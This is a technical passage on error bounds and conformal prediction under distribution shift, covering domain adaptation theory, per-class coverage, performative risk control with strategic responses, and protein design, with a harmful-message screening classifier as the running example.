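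If the source data contained the same messages, covariate shift would rule out at least one of these worlds, because the source labels would also apply to the target. The assumption does not help with messages that the source population lacks, such as the enciphered ones described earlier. Suppose that these make up 10% of target messages, and that the other 90% have the usual target mix, on which the screening classifier errs 2.5% of the time. Under covariate shift, the target error could then be anywhere from 2.25% to 12.25%. An operator who can recognize the cipher can use unlabeled messages to determine the width of this range, but not where the error lies within it.

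Some developers respond to a shift by training the classifier on features that look alike in both populations. In domain-adversarial learning, they train a second network to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, and adjust the features until it no longer can. Such features might place each enciphered message close to some ordinary one. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that making the inputs look similar cannot create labels where the source has no information.

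### When the inputs are new but similar

New target inputs often resemble source inputs, which might seem to be enough. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied which kinds of resemblance allow an algorithm to learn a good target classifier from labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs. They judge the algorithm against a hypothesis class H, which is a fixed collection of classifiers such as all linear ones, and they use two measures of similarity:

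- **The distance between the inputs, relative to H.** For each pair of classifiers h and h′ in H, compare how often they disagree under P and under Q. The distance is d = 2 · max |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|, where the maximum is over all pairs.
- **The best joint error.** This is λ = min [P(h errs) + Q(h errs)] over all h in H. It is small if some single classifier does well on both populations.

If both are small, the source error carries over. Let h* be the classifier with the best joint error. When h errs on a target input, either h* errs too or the two disagree, so Q(h errs) ≤ Q(h* errs) + Q(h ≠ h*). Moving the disagreement from Q to P costs at most d/2. Under P, the two can disagree only where at least one of them errs (with two labels or more), so P(h ≠ h*) ≤ P(h errs) + P(h* errs). Together,

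Q(h errs) ≤ P(h errs) + λ + d/2.

The term d/2 is the discrepancy distance of Mansour and co-authors, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) compares with d. The operator can estimate d/2 from unlabeled samples if H is not too flexible, but cannot estimate λ this way because it depends on target labels.

The bound can be loose even when the operator knows both terms. In the screening example, d/2 is 0.30 if H contains two classifiers that disagree on exactly the indirect messages. If f has the best joint error, λ is 1% + 2.5% = 3.5%. The bound on the target error is then 34.5%, which is looser than the 31% from total variation.

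Ben-David and colleagues prove that neither a small d nor a small λ alone guarantees a low target error, even if the operator also knows that the shift is a pure covariate shift. For either measure and any ε above 0, there are source and target populations where every learning algorithm, at every sample size, fails under some labeling rule that satisfies covariate shift and keeps that measure below ε. Failing here means that the learned classifier has a target error of at least 50% with probability at least 50%.

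Their construction for a small distance places the inputs on a line between 0 and 1. Source inputs occupy every second point of a fine grid, and target inputs occupy the points between them. H contains the threshold classifiers, which answer 1 below some point and 0 above it. Any two of these disagree on an interval, and every interval has almost the same probability in both populations. With 1,000 points of each kind, d is 0.002. All source labels are 0. The target labels are all 1 in one world and all 0 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no point has both a source label and a target label. Any classifier's errors in the two worlds add up to 100%, so every dataset leads the algorithm to an error of at least 50% in one of them. In at least one world, therefore, the algorithm has an error of at least 50% with probability at least 50%. λ is close to 1 in the world with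 opposite labels, but this cannot be detected from the data.

To make λ small instead, they spread the source inputs over the whole line and confine the target inputs to a short strip at the end. Suppose the source labels are 1 everywhere except between 0.97 and 0.99, where they are 0, and all target inputs lie between 0.99 and 1. Within this strip, source and target points alternate as before. If the target labels are all 1, the classifier that always predicts 1 errs on 2% of source inputs and no target inputs. If the target labels are all 0, the threshold at 0.97 errs on 1% of source inputs and no target inputs. A good joint classifier exists in both cases, but the algorithm cannot know which case it is in.

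Reweighting the source data to match the target inputs on every interval does not help. The table shows the target error when an algorithm chooses the best threshold for the source data with and without this reweighting.

| Source data used | Target labels all 1 | Target labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 100% | 0% |
| Reweighted to match the target | 0% | 100% |

These constructions require that no target input occurs in the source. If every target input had some chance of occurring there, enough source labels would reveal the rule. But Ben-David and colleagues note that when the possible inputs far outnumber those sampled, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples. With a million equally likely inputs and 100 draws from each population, the chance of even one shared input is about 1%. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that the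 total sample size an algorithm needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the populations are related, and even if some classifier in a small class makes no target errors. The paper also describes some settings where most of that sample can be unlabeled target inputs, while the labeled source sample stays at its usual size.

The number of possible messages or photographs is practically unlimited, so assuming covariate shift is useful for them only with a further assumption, such as that similar inputs usually have the same label.

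### Bounds from a second classifier that disagrees

Labels that alternate from one point to the next are unlikely in practice, and the theorems are statements about the worst case. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, propose a bound that excludes the worst cases by assumption. They define the disagreement discrepancy between f and another classifier h as

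Δ(f, h) = Q(f ≠ h) − P(f ≠ h).

If h is the true labeling rule, disagreeing with h is the same as making an error, so the target error equals the source error plus Δ(f, true rule). Nobody knows the true rule on the target, so the operator trains a critic, a classifier from a chosen class that agrees with f as much as possible on source inputs and disagrees as much as possible on target inputs. Training the critic requires no target labels. The key assumption is that Δ(f, true rule) is at most Δ(f, critic). The target error is then at most the source error plus Δ(f, critic), plus an allowance for finite samples. The method also assumes that training finds such a critic, which is one reason for the "almost" in the title.

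Suppose the critic with the largest discrepancy in the screening example disagrees with f on 20% of indirect messages and on no plain ones. Its discrepancy is 8% − 2% = 6 percentage points, so the limit is 7%, while the true error is 2.5%. A critic flexible enough to disagree with f on every indirect message would raise the limit to 31%. Using a less flexible class of critics lowers the limit but makes the assumption more doubtful.

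Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the assumption is plausible because the critic is trained to contradict f, while the true labels were not chosen in response to f. The argument is weaker when people write messages to get past f. The assumption fails in world 2, where the true discrepancy is 99 points. Unlabeled data cannot test the assumption, because the operator would train exactly the same critic in world 1.

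### False negatives and other per-class rates

An overall error bound may not meet the operator's needs. If 5% of messages are harmful, a classifier that misses all of them can still have an error rate of 5%. The false-negative rate is the fraction of harmful messages that the classifier passes as acceptable. Suppose the 10,000 validation messages from the screening example, with their 100 errors, divide as follows.

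| Wording | Harmful | Missed | Acceptable | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 400 | 10 | 8,600 | 35 |
| Indirect | 100 | 40 | 900 | 15 |
| All | 500 | 50 | 9,500 | 50 |

The source false-negative rate is 50 in 500, or 10%, and the false-positive rate is 0.53%.

Under label shift, both rates carry over unchanged, because messages within each class keep the same distribution. The overall error still changes. If harmful messages rise from 5% to 15% of the total, it becomes 0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 0.53%, or about 1.95%. The operator can find the new share without target labels by counting how many messages the classifier flags. In this case it flags 13.95%, and

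(13.95% − 0.53%) / (90% − 0.53%) = 15%.

The denominator is the difference between the fractions of harmful and acceptable messages that the classifier flags. If that difference is small, a small error in the count causes a large error in the estimated share.

For prediction sets, the operator calibrates a separate threshold for each class (Mondrian calibration). Each class then keeps its coverage under label shift, whatever the new class proportions are.

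Under covariate shift, the false-negative rate changes, but the density ratio corrects it. The operator adds up the weights of the missed harmful messages and divides by the weights of all harmful messages:

(10 × 0.667 + 40 × 4) / (400 × 0.667 + 100 × 4) = 25%.

The false-negative rate rises from 10% to 25% because indirect messages make up a larger share of the harmful ones. The two assumptions therefore lead to very different estimates, and unlabeled inputs can sometimes rule one of them out. In the source data, 20% of harmful messages and 9.5% of acceptable ones are indirect. Under label shift, no mix of the two classes can be more than 20% indirect, so label shift cannot hold if 40% of the target population is indirect.

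When both the inputs and the labeling pattern may change, the operator cannot recover per-class rates from unlabeled target data. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* by comparing two target populations with the same inputs. For example, suppose that 7% of target messages are harmful in familiar ways, and the classifier misses a tenth of them. Another 3% are of a kind that the classifier confidently passes as acceptable. The false-negative rate is 10% if this second group is acceptable, but 37% if it is harmful, because the classifier then misses 3.7 of the 10 harmful messages in every 100.

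An operator without target labels can always cover harmful messages by including the harmful label in every prediction set, but this makes the sets larger. To cover 90% of harmful messages in the second case, the operator has to include the harmful label for at least two thirds of the doubtful messages. In the first case, none of those inclusions are needed, and they might send 2% of all messages to human reviewers unnecessarily. Han and colleagues prove that every rule that doesn't use target labels, even one that makes random choices, produces larger sets than necessary in one of the two populations.

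They also measured how well per-class thresholds from source data work under real shifts. Each cell below gives the result with one shared threshold, then the result with per-class thresholds. The target coverage was 90%.

| Shift | Classes | Average coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean to corrupted images | 100 | 83.8%, 82.4% | 38.7%, 66.9% | 2.6, 3.6 |
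| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1%, 97.4% | 19.2%, 86.4% | 1.6, 3.3 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2%, 94.5% | 45.6%, 61.7% | 4.9, 13.9 |
| Human actions, new dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1%, 49.4% | 0.0%, 0.1% | 0.72, 0.75 |

Per-class thresholds helped greatly on Office-Home but had no effect on the human-action data. On DomainNet, they raised coverage for the worst class but lowered average coverage among the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0%. The source thresholds alone were not enough to predict these results.

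### From photographs to sketches

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested the vision-language models CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. These models compare an image with a written description of each class, so they can classify images without training on labeled examples of those classes. Sharma and Dutta calibrated prediction sets to a target coverage of 90% on 25,000 ImageNet photographs, then applied the sets to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings for each of the same 1,000 classes.

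Average coverage fell only to about 86% for all three models, but the worst class had zero coverage. With 50 drawings per class, some classes will show low coverage by chance. Sharma and Dutta therefore simulated 1,000 classes, each with a true coverage of 90%, and the lowest observed coverage was below 70% in only 2.5% of simulations. On the real drawings, 10% to 12% of classes had coverage below 70%.

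Average coverage stayed high because the prediction sets nearly always contained the true label when the model's first guess was right. They contained it only 65% to 75% of the time when the guess was wrong, and in the worst classes most guesses were wrong. A class's coverage on sketches had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the model's accuracy on those sketches, but below 0.2 with coverage, accuracy or confidence on photographs of the class. The operator therefore could not have used the measures on photographs to identify the failing classes in advance.

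The table shows the fixes tried with CLIP. Clustered calibration pools classes that behave similarly. Conf-OT uses optimal transport to align the scores of the calibration images and the unlabeled target images.

| Calibration | Target data used | Average coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | none | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Per-class thresholds from photographs | none | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
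| Clustered | none | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | unlabeled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Per-class thresholds from sketches | labeled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Conf-OT almost restored average coverage without target labels, but only labeled sketches helped the worst class. Chance alone could produce the remaining gap between 75% and 90%, since the simulated floor was 70%. Calibrating per class on the model's own guesses did worse than using one shared threshold, because the guesses are wrong in exactly the classes that need a higher threshold. When the target coverage was raised to 99.9%, the prediction sets averaged 453 labels but covered only 31% of the worst class.

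Better models did not fix the low coverage either. Accuracy on sketches rose from 48% with the smallest version of CLIP to 61% with the largest, but the fraction of classes below 70% coverage barely changed. The same was true of the other two model families.

The shift causes only part of this. Even on unshifted ImageNet photographs, a single threshold for all classes covered only about 20% of the worst class. On a dataset of 196 kinds of car, CLIP covered 90% of unshifted images overall but only 18% of the worst kind. Classes differ in difficulty in any population, and per-class calibration can correct for that when source and target match. But the difficult classes on sketches were different from those on photographs. The thresholds that classes needed on photographs had a rank correlation of at most 0.20 with those they needed on sketches.

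Other image classifiers show similar failures. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) found frequent violations of per-class coverage on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. They also found that adding a translucent watermark to ImageNet photographs lowered average coverage for most of the models and methods they tested.

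### How many target labels repair the guarantee

An operator who has labels from the target population can calibrate on them alone, without assuming anything about the shift. The number of labels required depends on the guarantee, and the table gives the smallest number that allows finite thresholds at α = 10%. The last row is for a guarantee that covers all classes at once with 95% confidence, using the procedure of Han and colleagues.

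| Guarantee on the target population | 2 classes | 60 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Coverage in each class, averaged over calibration sets | 18 | 540 | 9,000 |
| Coverage in every class for this calibration set | 84 | 4,440 | 101,000 |

The last row is calculated as follows. With m labels in a class, the most cautious finite threshold is the highest of the m scores. It is too low only if all m scores fall below the class's true 90% quantile, which has probability 0.9^m. Han and colleagues require this probability to be at most δ/(2K) for each of the K classes, which takes 42 labels per class for K = 2, 74 for K = 60 and 101 for K = 1,000. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 drawings per class, too few to certify every class this way.

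The weaker per-class guarantee allows some classes to have low coverage. Sharma and Dutta found that the worst class had a coverage of 41% to 46% with 10 labeled sketches per class, and 50% to 55% with 15. When the threshold is the highest of 10 scores, a class's true coverage is below 48% with probability 0.48^10, or about one in 1,500. Among 1,000 classes, there is roughly an even chance that at least one has true coverage below 48%.

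These are minimum numbers, and thresholds based on them can be inaccurate or too cautious. Han and colleagues prove that, to get the threshold within ε of the ideal one in every class, the number of labels per class must grow in proportion to log K / ε², and that this rate is enough if the scores are reasonably dense near the threshold. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many labels. In their test on 60 human actions, ordinary per-class calibration on target labels needed about 42 labels per class to cover the weakest tenth of classes as well as source calibration did. With 79 labels per class, the procedure that protects every class at once gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary target calibration, and with 149 its sets were still 2.25 times as large.

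Rare classes increase the number of labels needed if the operator labels target inputs at random. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, with the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest, and collected 91 times as many labels as there were classes. Divided equally among the classes, those labels would have been just enough to make every threshold finite, but with random labelling, 59% of the thresholds were infinite on average.

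Bounding a fixed classifier's false-negative rate is simpler. The operator applies the test set bound to labeled harmful messages from the target. If the classifier misses 25 of 100 such messages, its false-negative rate is at most about 33%, with 95% confidence. If 6.7% of target messages are harmful, as in the covariate-shift example, the operator needs to label about 1,500 randomly sampled messages to find 100 harmful ones. The operator can use the same labels for the covariate-shift diagnostic described earlier.

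An operator with only a few hundred target labels can aim for something between average coverage and coverage in every class. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses half of the labels to train an audit model, which predicts from an input whether the original classifier will be right. If the classifier labels a message acceptable with 99% confidence, but the audit model gives that label only a 60% chance of being right, the method replaces the probabilities with 0.6 for acceptable and 0.4 for harmful, so the prediction set is more likely to contain both labels. The method then calibrates on the other half of the labels. It guarantees average coverage for any shift and any audit model, however poor. With 200 labels, 100 remain for calibration, so coverage typically varies by about 3 percentage points between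 calibration sets.

The second version also guarantees coverage within groups that the audit model defines, such as inputs where it estimates that the classifier has at most a 70% chance of being right. The number of labels needed depends on the number of groups instead of the number of classes. If the groups are instead defined by the classifier's true reliability, errors in the audit model weaken the guarantee. For example, if a group contains 20% of inputs and the audit model puts 2% of all inputs on the wrong side of the 70% limit, the guaranteed coverage falls by 11 percentage points at α = 10%.

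Neither version guarantees coverage for each class. Harmful messages make up 6.7% of the target population in the screening example, so prediction sets could leave out the correct label for every one of them and still reach 90% coverage on average. An operator who needs to bound the rate of missed harmful messages has to label enough harmful messages before or during deployment.

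## Performative risk control: a threshold that changes its own data

Labels from the target population support an error bound only while that population stays the same. When an operator uses those labels to set a new threshold, the people it affects may respond, as when senders reword messages that a filter would flag or borrowers change the details that a lender scores. The operator then needs a bound for the population under the new threshold, but the labels come from the population under the old one.

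In 2020, Perdomo and co-authors introduced a general framework for this feedback, called performative prediction. In place of a single target distribution Q, it uses a distribution map D. If the operator deploys a model with settings θ, the resulting inputs and labels follow the distribution D(θ). The settings can be all the weights of a model or just one threshold. The map has sensitivity ε if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

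for every pair of settings, where W is again the Wasserstein distance. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give a standard example. People who face a linear classifier with weights θ change their features from x to x − εθ, so a change of one unit in the weights moves every input by ε.

### Settling, oscillating and chasing

Suppose the screening system flags a message when the classifier's probability of harm reaches a cutoff, and the operator wants to miss at most 10% of harmful messages. After each deployment, the operator labels new messages and sets the next cutoff so that 10% of the harmful ones score below it. The table shows three invented examples of how senders might respond.

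| Senders' response | Next cutoff | First five cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| They adapt partly to each change | 0.2 + 0.5 × current | 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.425 |
| Subtle senders leave when the cutoff is low and return when it is high | 1.2 − current | 0.80, 0.40, 0.80, 0.40, 0.80 |
| They always keep their messages slightly below the cutoff | current − 0.05 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 |

In the first case, each change in the cutoff causes a further change half as large, and the cutoff settles at 0.40. Until then, it is slightly too high for the messages that arrive in response to it, so the system misses more than 10% of the harmful ones. In the second case, the system misses more than 10% in every other round. In the third, it does so in every round, and the cutoff falls until the system flags nearly everything.

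A similar condition applies to retraining a whole model on the latest data. Let β be the most the gradient of the loss can change when the data move by one unit, and let μ be the minimum curvature of the loss. A change of one unit in the model moves the data by at most ε, which moves the best model by at most εβ/μ. If εβ/μ is below 1, retraining converges to a single model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if the loss lacks the required smoothness or curvature, or if the sensitivity ε is too high.

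Farina and Perdomo describe a case in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A model that retrains on the latest outcome alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. Institutions that act on a cutoff can cause such jumps in outcomes. In data from Wisconsin public schools, for example, students' chances of graduating jump at the predicted probability below which schools intervene.

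Training on all past outcomes instead of only the latest helps in the alternating example because the predictions then approach 1/2. More generally, Farina and Perdomo prove that if the training method is a no-regret algorithm, choosing at random among the models it produces over a long run gives a stable mixture, however people respond. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

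### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss of any model on the data its own deployment produces. Retraining on that data then returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce.

The stable prediction can differ from the optimal one. Suppose an event occurs with probability 0.3 + 0.5θ when the published prediction is θ, and the loss is the squared error. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, approaching 0.6. This prediction is stable because the event then occurs 60% of the time, and its expected loss is 0.24. The optimal prediction is 1, which raises the event's probability to 80% and lowers the expected loss to 0.20. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have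 the highest loss of any model, even when retraining converges to it.

Stability is still useful for error bounds because the population stops changing. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study prediction sets for the population that a stable predictor produces. They measure sensitivity in total variation, so changing the predictor by one unit changes the probability of any event by at most L. If the operator deploys a predictor within distance d of the stable one and calibrates on the resulting data, coverage on the stable population is at least 1 − α − Ld, because the two populations differ by at most Ld in total variation.

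Getting close to the stable predictor becomes harder as L approaches 1. In the example above, raising the constant 0.3 by 0.01 raises the stable prediction by 0.01/(1 − 0.5) = 0.02. At L = 0.9, the same change would raise it by 0.1. The data needed for a given precision therefore grow in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. A line fitted to Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulation results gives the sample size needed to bring excess miscoverage below 2 percentage points as about 200 at L = 0 and 1,300 at L = 0.7.

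When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and useful sets for every possible response. Suppose an event's probability is always 0.1 percentage points above the prediction in one world, capped at 99.9%, and always 0.1 points below it in another, with a floor of 0.1%. Any single prediction produces almost the same data in both worlds, but the stable prediction is 99.9% in the first and 0.1% in the second, so they require opposite prediction sets. For any sample size, a small enough gap between probability and prediction makes the two worlds too similar to tell apart.

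This result applies to the population at the stable point. An operator who stops retraining and calibrates on data from the current predictor still has the ordinary guarantee, as long as people respond to the predictor and not to the calibrated threshold.

### Lowering a threshold while keeping every round safe

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, address the case where people respond to the threshold. The classifier stays fixed, and the operator deploys a new threshold λ in each round. A higher λ is more cautious and never increases the loss. The operator starts with a λ at which the loss is certain to be zero, such as one that sends every message to a human reviewer, then lowers it step by step, keeping the expected loss at or below a limit α throughout.

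After each round, the operator collects n labeled examples from the population that the current threshold has produced. The next threshold is the lowest λ for which

(observed loss at λ) + c + τ · (current threshold − λ) ≤ α.

The observed loss is the average loss that λ would have on the current data. The margin c allows for sampling error, and the last term allows for people's response to the change. The procedure stops when the next step would be very small.

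The operator must choose τ to be at least γ, the sensitivity of the losses to the deployed threshold. Deploying λ instead of λ′ can move the distribution of losses, evaluated at any fixed threshold, by a Wasserstein distance of at most γ · |λ − λ′|. This condition covers changes in inputs and labels, but only to the extent that they affect the loss.

The proof that each round is safe has four steps:

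1. The data come from the old threshold's population. On that population, the new threshold's expected loss is at most the observed loss plus c, except with probability δ/T, where T is the maximum number of rounds.
2. By the rule above, this expected loss is at most α − τ · (step size).
3. Deploying the new threshold changes the population. Two loss distributions cannot differ in their averages by more than the Wasserstein distance between them, so the expected loss rises by at most γ · (step size).
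4. The expected loss after deployment is therefore at most α − (τ − γ) · (step size), which is no higher than α. Adding up the failure probabilities over T rounds gives a total of at most δ.

For example, suppose the operator calibrates only on harmful messages, so the loss is the fraction the system misses. The limit is 10%, c is 1 percentage point and τ is 0.5. The current λ is 0.50, and a λ of 0.46 would have missed 7% of the current harmful messages. The allowance for senders' response is 0.5 × 0.04, or 2 points, so the total is 7% + 1% + 2% = 10% and the operator can deploy 0.46. The true miss rate will be at most 7% + 1% + 1.2% = 9.2% if γ is 0.3, but it could reach 12% if γ is 1.

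With the same probability of at least 1 − δ, the expected loss in the last round is also at least α − Δα, where Δα is a tolerance that the operator chooses. This lower limit prevents the procedure from stopping at a needlessly cautious threshold. The procedure stops when a step is no larger than (Δα − 2c)/(2τ). Sampling error then accounts for at most 2c of the gap below α, and the allowance and response together account for at most 2τ times the step, so the gap is at most Δα. A larger τ requires smaller steps and usually more rounds. If Δα is too small for the available data, the method returns the initial safe threshold.

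### Credit applicants who adjust their scores

Li and colleagues tested the method on a public credit dataset of about 150,000 people, about 10,000 of whom had a serious delinquency. They trained a logistic regression on 1,500 people from each class and formed a roughly balanced test population from the rest. The system automatically accepts an application if the predicted probability of delinquency is at most 1 − λ and otherwise sends it to a human. The loss is 1 for an automatically accepted applicant who becomes delinquent and 0 otherwise.

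In Li and colleagues' simulation, applicants lowered their predicted probability by up to 0.3 if that would get them below the cutoff, without changing their actual behavior. Each round used 2,000 labeled applicants, with a limit of α = 30%, a tolerance of 8.2 points and δ = 10%. By their formulas, sampling error accounts for about 7 of those 8.2 points. The 30% limit is lenient, since accepting everyone would give a loss of about 43%. They calculated that γ was at most 1.38 and ran 1,000 trials with different splits of the data.

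With τ = 2, above the calculated sensitivity of 1.38, the final loss was almost always between 21.8% and 30%, as the theorem requires. The same was true with τ = 1, which is too small for the guarantee to apply. The failure rate passed 10% somewhere between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2. Li and colleagues suggest that the true sensitivity may lie between those two values, because 1.38 is an upper bound based on the most crowded part of the score distribution.

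An underestimate can have lasting effects because the procedure never raises λ. If the step to 0.46 produced a miss rate of 12%, the next round's data would probably show that the limit had been exceeded. But the procedure would then keep λ at 0.46, stop because λ had not changed, and return that threshold.

A second experiment controlled the average loss among the worst 10% of cases, using the original class proportions and a random cost for each delinquency. Any change in the losses could fall entirely within that worst tenth, so τ must be ten times γ. Here γ was at most 0.205, so τ had to be at least 2.05. With 10,000 applicants per round and a limit of 25%, Li and colleagues report final losses within their tolerance of 12 points.

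These simulations had a label for every applicant, but a real lender has no repayment record for people it rejected. To test a less cautious threshold, the lender needs outcomes for applicants whom the current threshold did not accept automatically. If human reviewers reject many of them, the lender cannot calculate the observed loss for that threshold.

### Modeling how people alter their features

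*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) avoids repeated deployments by modeling in advance how people could respond. The operator specifies a set of possible alterations, from no change to the most effective change people could manage. For each labeled calibration example, the operator finds the highest nonconformity score the true label could have under any of these alterations, then sets the threshold from these worst-case scores in the usual way.

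Suppose the classifier gives a harmful message a 95% probability of being harmful, so the harmful label has a score of 0.05. If the modeled rewording could lower that probability to 60%, calibration uses the worst-case score of 0.40 instead. The worst-case scores of the calibration messages and a new message are exchangeable, so the usual ranking argument applies. With probability at least 1 − α, the prediction set contains the true label whichever of the modeled alterations the sender uses.

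The method assumes that altering the features does not change the true label. This holds for a reworded threat, which is still a threat, but it may fail for a borrower who pays off a debt to improve a score, because that borrower may also become more likely to repay the next loan. The method also requires that the alterations not depend on the final threshold, although the operator can include the responses to every possible threshold.

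Csillag and colleagues simulated two kinds of alteration. In the first, people choose the change that maximizes benefit minus cost. In the second, people repeatedly try a few small random changes and keep the best. The table gives coverage for the first kind, with a target of 90%. The retrained models had already learned from altered data.

| Dataset | Model | Standard conformal | Strategic conformal |
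|---|---|---|---|
| Student dropout | Ordinary | 57% | 90% |
| Student dropout | Retrained | 76% | 91% |
| Spam email | Ordinary | 15% | 91% |
| Spam email | Retrained | 40% | 90% |
| Online shopping | Ordinary | 44% | 89% |
| Online shopping | Retrained | 64% | 89% |

The protection can make the sets much less informative. On spam email, with only two labels, the ordinary model's sets grew by 1.06 labels on average, which suggests that many contained both. The retrained model's sets grew by 0.38 labels on average.

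In these tests, people altered their features exactly as the calibration model assumed. When the simulated population instead put in less effort than assumed, coverage held. When it put in more, coverage generally fell below the target, unless the assumed effort was already so high that further effort changed little. Csillag and colleagues also bound the loss of coverage by the average total variation distance between the modeled and actual altered features. This bound is vacuous if the model predicts one exact alteration and people make a slightly different one, so they recommend adding some randomness to the model.

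Strategic conformal prediction therefore needs a detailed model of behavior, while performative risk control needs labeled data from every round and a single upper bound on how much the data respond to the threshold.

### Estimating sensitivity from past deployments

An operator can estimate γ by applying the same threshold to data from two deployments. In the earlier example, λ = 0.46 would have missed 7% of the harmful messages sent while the threshold was 0.50. If it misses 8.2% once deployed, the response to the new threshold added 1.2 percentage points for a threshold change of 0.04, which gives a sensitivity of 0.012 / 0.04 = 0.3. The operator can get more estimates by repeating the calculation for other evaluation thresholds and other pairs of deployments. γ must be at least as large as the highest true sensitivity.

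Small steps make these estimates imprecise. With 7,000 labeled harmful messages from each round, the 95% interval for this estimate runs from about 0.08 to 0.52, slightly above the operator's τ of 0.5. A larger step would give a more precise estimate, but the operator would first need to know the sensitivity to take it safely. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend pilot deployments, which limit the harm while the operator collects data.

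Even a precise estimate of the sensitivity applies only to the thresholds already tried. In the credit simulation, the sensitivity near a cutoff is the share of applicants who become delinquent (0.432) times the density of their scores at the edge of what they can alter. The sensitivity is about 0.22 where that density is 0.5, and 1.38 at the peak density of 3.2. A lender that had tried cutoffs only where the density is low would have no evidence of this increase before reaching the peak. Because performative risk control lowers λ in every round, each new threshold is outside the range already tried.

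People may also respond differently beyond that range. Senders might ignore the filter until the cutoff makes rewording worthwhile, then share a method that works. Data collected soon after a change can miss responses that take months to develop. The distribution map also assumes the population depends only on the current threshold. If it depends on past thresholds too, an operator who returns to λ = 0.50 after a failure at 0.46 may not get the old miss rate back, because senders who have learned a method that works can keep using it.

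## Protein design and best-of-n sampling: outputs optimized against a classifier

An operator can only estimate how senders or borrowers will respond to a threshold. But the operator can calculate the shift when a program generates the inputs by a known sampling rule, as in protein design. An engineer measures the fitness of some proteins, such as how brightly they glow, trains a regression model on the measurements, and uses the model to choose new proteins with higher predicted fitness. The chosen proteins may be the ones whose fitness the model overestimates, so the engineer needs error bounds for those proteins in particular.

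### When a model chooses its own test inputs

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. A protein's fitness does not depend on how the engineer found it, so the distribution of Y given X stays the same. But the new protein depends on the training data through the model, which violates the airfoil proof's independence assumption.

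With plenty of data, the engineer can hold out some measurements from training and calibrate on those. Once the model is fixed, the calibration examples and the new protein are independent, and weighted conformal prediction applies unchanged. The engineer also knows the density ratio. In the experiments, the rule chooses protein x with probability proportional to exp(λμ(x)), where μ(x) is the predicted fitness and λ sets how strongly the rule favors high predictions. The training distribution is often known too, because laboratories commonly create training proteins by randomly mutating a natural one.

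An engineer with only a few hundred measurements may prefer full conformal prediction, which trains and calibrates on the same data. To test a candidate label y, the method adds the new protein with that label to the n training examples. Each of the n+1 examples then has a weight proportional to

(probability that the rule would choose x_i after training on the other n examples) / (probability of x_i in the training population).

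As in the airfoil proof, the weights are the relative probabilities that each example is the new one. If example i is the new one, the other n were the training data, and the sampling rule chose x_i using a model trained on them. Coverage of at least 1−α then follows as before. The sampling rule's normalizing constant does not cancel as it did in the airfoil experiment, because each weight uses a differently trained model.

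Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 fluorescent proteins, which cover every combination of two variants at 13 positions. In each of 2,000 trials per setting, they trained a linear model on 96, 192 or 384 proteins and designed one new protein. On blue brightness, coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. But strong optimization made the intervals less informative. At λ = 6, one extra unit of predicted fitness makes a protein about 400 times as likely to be chosen, and many intervals from 96 or 192 training proteins spanned the whole range of measured fitness. On red brightness, raising λ above 2 increased the predicted fitness but made the whole interval less likely to lie above the fitness of a natural protein.

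Another test used virus-shell proteins for gene therapy, with 10,000 measurements set aside for calibration. Coverage was very close to 90% at every λ from 1 to 7. Almost no intervals were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were infinite at λ = 7. An engineer can use these results to decide how strongly to optimize.

### Repeated rounds and recorded probabilities

Design often takes several rounds, and each new measurement changes the model used to choose the next protein. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to any joint distribution that has a density. The probability that example i came last is the total density of all orderings that put it last, divided by the total density of all orderings. Conformal prediction keeps its coverage guarantee when these probabilities are used as weights.

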